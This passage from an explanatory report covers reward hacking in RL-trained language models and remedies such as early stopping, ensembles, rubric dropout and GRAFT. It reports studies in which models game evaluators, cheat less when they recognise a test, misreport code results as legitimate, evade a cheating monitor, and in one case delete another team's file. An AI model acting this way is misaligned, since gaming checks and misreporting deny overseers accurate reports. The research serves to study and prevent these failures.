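A trusted measure can also mislead if the generator behaves well only when it expects good behaviour to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, with no safety training.

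They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set described an evaluator that rewards finishing a task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other reversed these preferences. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described an evaluator that rewards completion, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on which evaluator the documents had described.

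The same trend appeared in 14 coding tests, which used harmless preferences such as double quotation marks in code. During the run, the models increasingly followed the evaluator's supposed preference rather than those of users or developers. When the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences and didn't mention the evaluator, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little.

The study measured behaviour because a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. On tests aimed at this tendency, two of the o3 versions reasoned explicitly about an evaluator in 30% to 32% of cases, but 39% to 42% of their final actions targeted one, so a search for such reasoning would probably miss some cases. The study is good evidence that beliefs about the evaluator caused the difference in behaviour, because the two sets of documents contained opposite preferences. But the evidence comes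 from one training run without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. It doesn't show how often the released o3, or any current model, behaves this way.

### Cheating rates in released models

Test results for newer released models are more encouraging. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat when they carry out ordinary tasks as agents. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on average, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

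*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

The tracker compares models fairly on the same tasks, but it can't show why one model cheats less than another. Its developer may have fixed the evaluators, trained directly against cheating or produced a model that is better at recognising tests. The scenarios also cover only part of what agents do, and results for a finished model come too late to warn developers during training.

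There is some evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

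Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also hard to spot. The runs that an automatic grader had flagged looked like false alarms when peralice first read them, because the model described its solutions as legitimate. On closer inspection, peralice found that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

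## Preventing and repairing evaluator failure

When the proxy score and a trusted measure diverge, a developer can stop training sooner, improve the evaluator, change what it rewards, or control which weights suspect outputs update. The evidence for most of these remedies is narrow, as Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy in their survey against only one kind of scoring error.

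### Limiting how far training goes

Early stopping leaves the evaluator as it is. The developer saves copies of the generator during training, called checkpoints, tests each one with a trusted measure and keeps the best. This requires running the trusted tests and discarding any training done after the peak. The result can't be better than the run's best checkpoint, so if quality declines from the start, the developer is left with the original model.

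A KL penalty can have the same effect as stopping early. In the boiling-water example, a penalty of β = 0.5, measured from the original generator, produces exactly the probabilities of round 2, where true quality peaks at 0.32. A weaker penalty of β = 0.25 produces those of round 4, where quality is only 0.14. The strength of the penalty determines how far the generator moves along the same path it follows over the rounds.

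Gao and colleagues found much the same with real models. They used PPO to train a generator with 1.2 billion weights against a reward model of the same size, and varied the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, true quality was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made quality level off earlier, as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy score and true quality, so the team left it out of their other experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

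A penalty is still useful when trusted tests are too expensive to run often. But it holds back good changes along with bad ones, and a developer needs some trusted measurements to choose β.

### Collecting labels on current outputs

Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents failed when their reward model learned only from early play, which suggests labelling the generator's current output. Optimisation makes the evaluator's mistake more common in that output, so people need fewer comparisons to find it. In the boiling-water example, suppose people compare 100 random pairs of replies. Only about 2 pairs would compare the faulty detailed reply with a different one at the start, but about 38 would by round 2.

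Once the developer corrects that mistake, the next one may again be rare. The evidence on whether repeated corrections bring diminishing returns is indirect. Aouad and colleagues' data limit rises very slowly with the total number of comparisons, but it does not cover repeated rounds of labelling aimed at known faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a closer test, in which researchers searched for short strings that judges wrongly accepted, then retrained the judges to reject them. The average number of wrong outputs accepted during a GRPO run fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that such outputs had caused. A new search then found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

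Faulty tests for code can be cheaper to fix because the faults are often concentrated in a few sets of tests. One study in the survey examined 16 programs per task to find tests that accepted wrong answers. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. In another study, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

Retraining a whole reward model after every update to the generator takes too much computing, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, R2M, retrains only a small part of the reward model. As the generator processes a reply, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states, which change as it is trained. R2M feeds these into the reward model through a small added network. After each generator update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring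 replies to each prompt, then trains the added network and the final scoring layer to widen the gap between their scores.

On held-back comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% when paired with a Qwen generator and to 78.6% with a Llama one. The Llama generator, trained with GRPO, had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, compared with 29.5% with the ordinary reward model. In a similar setup, replacing the hidden states with random noise made the generator do worse than with the ordinary reward model, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information.

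R2M uses no new human labels, so it can repair only some errors. If the reward model overrates long replies, the highest-scoring reply in each group will tend to be long, and the update will reinforce the mistake. A simpler version, which updated only the scoring layer using the reward model's own scores, improved chat replies but lowered the win rate for summaries from 75.2% to 67.0%. The accuracy test used an existing dataset, so it doesn't show whether R2M stayed accurate on the unusual outputs that appear late in training.

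### Using several evaluators

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. Their scores are often similar on familiar outputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, so a developer can treat large differences as a warning. *Pessimistic scoring* uses the lowest score, or subtracts a penalty for these differences from the average.

Suppose three reward models give reply A scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and reply B scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0. Both replies average 2.0, but pessimistic scoring, which uses the lowest score, favours A by 1.9 to 0.5. If all three models were trained on ratings from people who liked long answers, a padded reply might get 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. It would win on both the average and the lowest score, because all three models have the same bias.

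In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles of reward models help to reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, found little improvement in accuracy. When they trained reward models with 2 billion weights on 40,000 comparisons, a single model chose the preferred reply in 68.8% of held-back pairs and an ensemble did so in 69.9%. With 400,000 comparisons, the figures were 72.1% and 72.8%, and the ensemble did slightly worse on RewardBench.

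The researchers' own method reached 74.2% with the smaller dataset. It describes each reply by a set of features, most of them at or near zero, and learns to give many features almost no weight. On a test where the worse reply was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The method also avoids training and running several large models. These results are on fixed pairs, though, and an ensemble that adds little accuracy on those pairs could still help with the rare outputs that optimisation finds.

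Adding judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Under the usual formula for averaging correlated errors, n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges would be equivalent to two if the correlation were 0.44, and adding more judges at that correlation would never raise the equivalent number above 2.3. One method of combining judges that accounts for shared errors beat majority voting on most tests, but in another study such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study used the combined judges to train a generator.

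### Changing the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric gives the generator the same targets throughout training. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "well organised", training reinforces that format on every prompt whose rubric includes the criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random share of the criteria at each step.

They first trained Qwen3-8B without this change, using GRPO on medical questions, with rubrics of about 30 criteria each and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, which has rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, too much to score every training output.

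True quality, as measured by the stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. By step 600, true quality on science questions had fallen 21.5 points from its peak. The answers were by then mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

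Dropout applies the same random subset of criteria to all the outputs for a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra judging because the judge still grades the full rubric in one call. The table gives true quality for the 8-billion-weight model.

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
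| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even with half the criteria left out, science quality fell by 16.4 points from its peak. The medical peaks were almost identical with and without dropout, so a developer who could run regular trusted tests would have done as well by stopping the untreated run near step 240. Dropout is more useful when a developer can't find the peak reliably. Leaving out 60% of the criteria made medical results slightly worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

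Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works by making advantages that rest on few criteria unreliable. Suppose one answer beats its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers keep an average advantage of 2 points. But the first loses its whole advantage half the time, while the second loses it only one time in 16. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not established that it explains the results.

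Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria cover the same requirement, leaving each out with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and leaves them out together. In the reported comparisons, it raised true quality by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the outputs lowered true quality, and medical quality averaged 27.0% late in training.

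Most of these results come from single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In the only setting that was repeated, two runs of a 4-billion-weight model on medical questions, both with ordinary 50% dropout, averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The difference between the two repeats is as large as the biggest medical gain from ordinary dropout at any model size. The largest model's gains of 6 to 7 points on science are better evidence. None of this would fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things, or a judge that wrongly approves the same trick on every criterion.

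### When fixing one bias creates another

One remedy for a generator that writes too much is to deduct points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a standard reward model. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and trained the model four times at each setting.

| Measure | No deduction | 8 points per 100 tokens |
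|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less factually accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the decline. Training without the deduction left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the deduction caused both changes.

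Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and the deduction for length lowers the scores of cautious ones further. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token caveat lowers the score by 0.8 points. The researchers call the result *bias substitution*, because optimisation shifts from the penalised feature to another that the evaluator also rewards. The experiment doesn't establish that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy, which could partly come from the model having less room to work out an answer.

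Length may be linked to flattery too. The researchers examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average. Penalising length could therefore favour agreement, although flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

A test on a fixed set of outputs can't rule out bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues proved that the same corrected reward model can improve one starting generator and harm another, even though its results on such a test are identical in both cases. They also tested a published length correction on five reward models. It cut the average correlation between score and length, measured across all prompts together, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models gave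 higher scores to shorter replies on one test and to longer replies on another after the correction. Best-of-n accuracy on school maths fell by 3.6 points with one of the models.

The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections to evaluators and found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend that developers test a corrected evaluator by using it for best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two different starting generators, and then measure correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the outputs. Biases that don't affect these four properties could still go unnoticed.

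### Confining what the model learns from cheating

Developers often use a program or judge, called a monitor, to look for cheating, and deduct points when it finds some. The deduction makes the monitor part of the evaluator, so training can favour cheats that the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the score unchanged and use the monitor to decide which weights to update.

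The GRAFT method freezes the original model and adds two sets of new weights, called "retain" and "forget". Both sets are active when the model writes its training outputs. Outputs that the monitor flags update only the forget set, while other outputs update both sets. After training, the developer deletes the forget set. The method also includes some training on a separate task with no known opportunities to cheat, using only the retain set, so that the model still works after the deletion.

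The main test used Qwen3-8B and number puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the code that tested the solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the check that it had used each number once, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

Without a remedy, the model replaced the test in most of its outputs. When flagged outputs lost points, it stopped replacing the test but removed the number check in about 26% of outputs, and the monitor would have flagged no cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of outputs during training, but deleting the added weights removed nearly all cheating of every kind. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model on a version of the task where cheating was impossible.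 When the researchers added and deleted the same weights but ignored the monitor, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

GRAFT worked even against cheats that the monitor couldn't detect. One explanation is that a model already earning full marks with a detectable cheat gains nothing by trying another. This can't explain all the results, because in some smaller experiments undetected cheats were still common during training and became rare after the deletion.

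In a further experiment, the researchers used GRAFT to fine-tune Qwen3-32B on examples of coding work. Half of the examples contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When later told to cheat, the model did so on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on examples with all the cheating filtered out cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods led to little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers ran the training only once for each method.

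The reinforcement learning experiments used models with up to 8 billion weights and tasks completed in a single reply. The monitors were simple programs with deliberately chosen blind spots, so the results may not carry over to a language-model judge. GRAFT can also delete useful skills, because ordinary outputs update both sets of weights. In six tests with a much smaller model, the retain-only training used the same task as the rest of training, with points deducted for flagged outputs. Without the retain-only training, performance on the intended task fell to almost nothing in two of the six. If the model cheats on every attempt, it produces no honest work for the retain set to learn from.

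### Repairing a run that is already failing

The first step is to stop the run and save its outputs, scores and checkpoints. The developer should then test the checkpoints with the trusted measure and return to the best one, after confirming its score on fresh prompts. Resuming from that checkpoint is usually better than continuing from the damaged generator. In the boiling-water example, correcting the evaluator after round 4 and continuing would take one more round just to return quality to about its round 2 level. In a real run, good outputs may have become so rare that the generator no longer produces any to reward.

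The trusted measure needs checking too. Gupta and Joshi describe generators whose outputs fooled both the training judge and the stronger judge that researchers used to assess them. People should therefore read a sample of outputs from the best and latest checkpoints without knowing which is which.

Next, the developer has to identify the fault that training rewarded. The most useful outputs to examine are those whose proxy scores rose while their trusted scores did not. Examining many together helps because a repeated phrase or format is hard to recognise in a single answer. In one study in the survey, an automatic detector of cheating in coding tasks did better when it compared ten transcripts at once, although it still missed many subtler cases. The developer can confirm a suspicion with probe pairs that differ only in the suspected feature.

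The remedy depends on what this inspection finds.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Remedy to try | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy score rises and trusted quality falls as one habit spreads | The evaluator rewards the habit | Label current outputs with and without it, then retrain | Other habits that are still rare |
| Reward models disagree about the top-scoring outputs | The outputs are unfamiliar | Label those outputs; use pessimistic scoring | Mistakes that all the models share |
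| Answers satisfy generic criteria but contain little substance | The rubric is easy to satisfy with a template | Rewrite the weak criteria; leave out random groups of criteria | Errors by the judge |
| One fault disappears and another grows | A penalty has moved optimisation elsewhere | Reduce the penalty; measure several features; consider GRAFT | Features that nobody measures |
| The checker rejects right answers in certain formats | Answer matching is too strict | Fix the matching; have a judge recheck rejections | Wrong answers that the judge accepts |
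| Learning is slow but trusted quality keeps rising | Random scoring errors | Train for longer; weaken any KL penalty | Slower training |
| Self-graded scores rise and accuracy falls | The model agrees on wrong answers | Add correct labels for carefully chosen problems | Errors on unlabelled problems |

For the first two rows, people should compare outputs from the restored checkpoint and the failed run without seeing their scores. The developer should set some of these comparisons aside before retraining the evaluator. If the fault lies in a test or a reference answer, fixing that test or answer is better than training a reward model to compensate for the fault.

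The repaired evaluator should pass both the old probe pairs and the new ones. Developers can also test it by having it choose the best of 1, 16 and 256 outputs from the restored checkpoint and asking people to judge the choices. If the choices get worse as the number of outputs rises, the evaluator isn't ready. Passing this test doesn't guarantee a safe run, because reinforcement learning can shift the generator's outputs much further than choosing the best of 256 does.

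The developer can then resume from the checkpoint and run trusted tests more often around the point where the first run began to fail. Any KL penalty should still measure distance from the original generator, since resetting the reference point would weaken the penalty. The developer should also keep the failed run's outputs out of other models' training data unless they score well on a trusted measure. In the study where two Qwen models picked up reward hacking from examples, Gupta and Joshi report that filtering by true quality instead of proxy score removed the problem.
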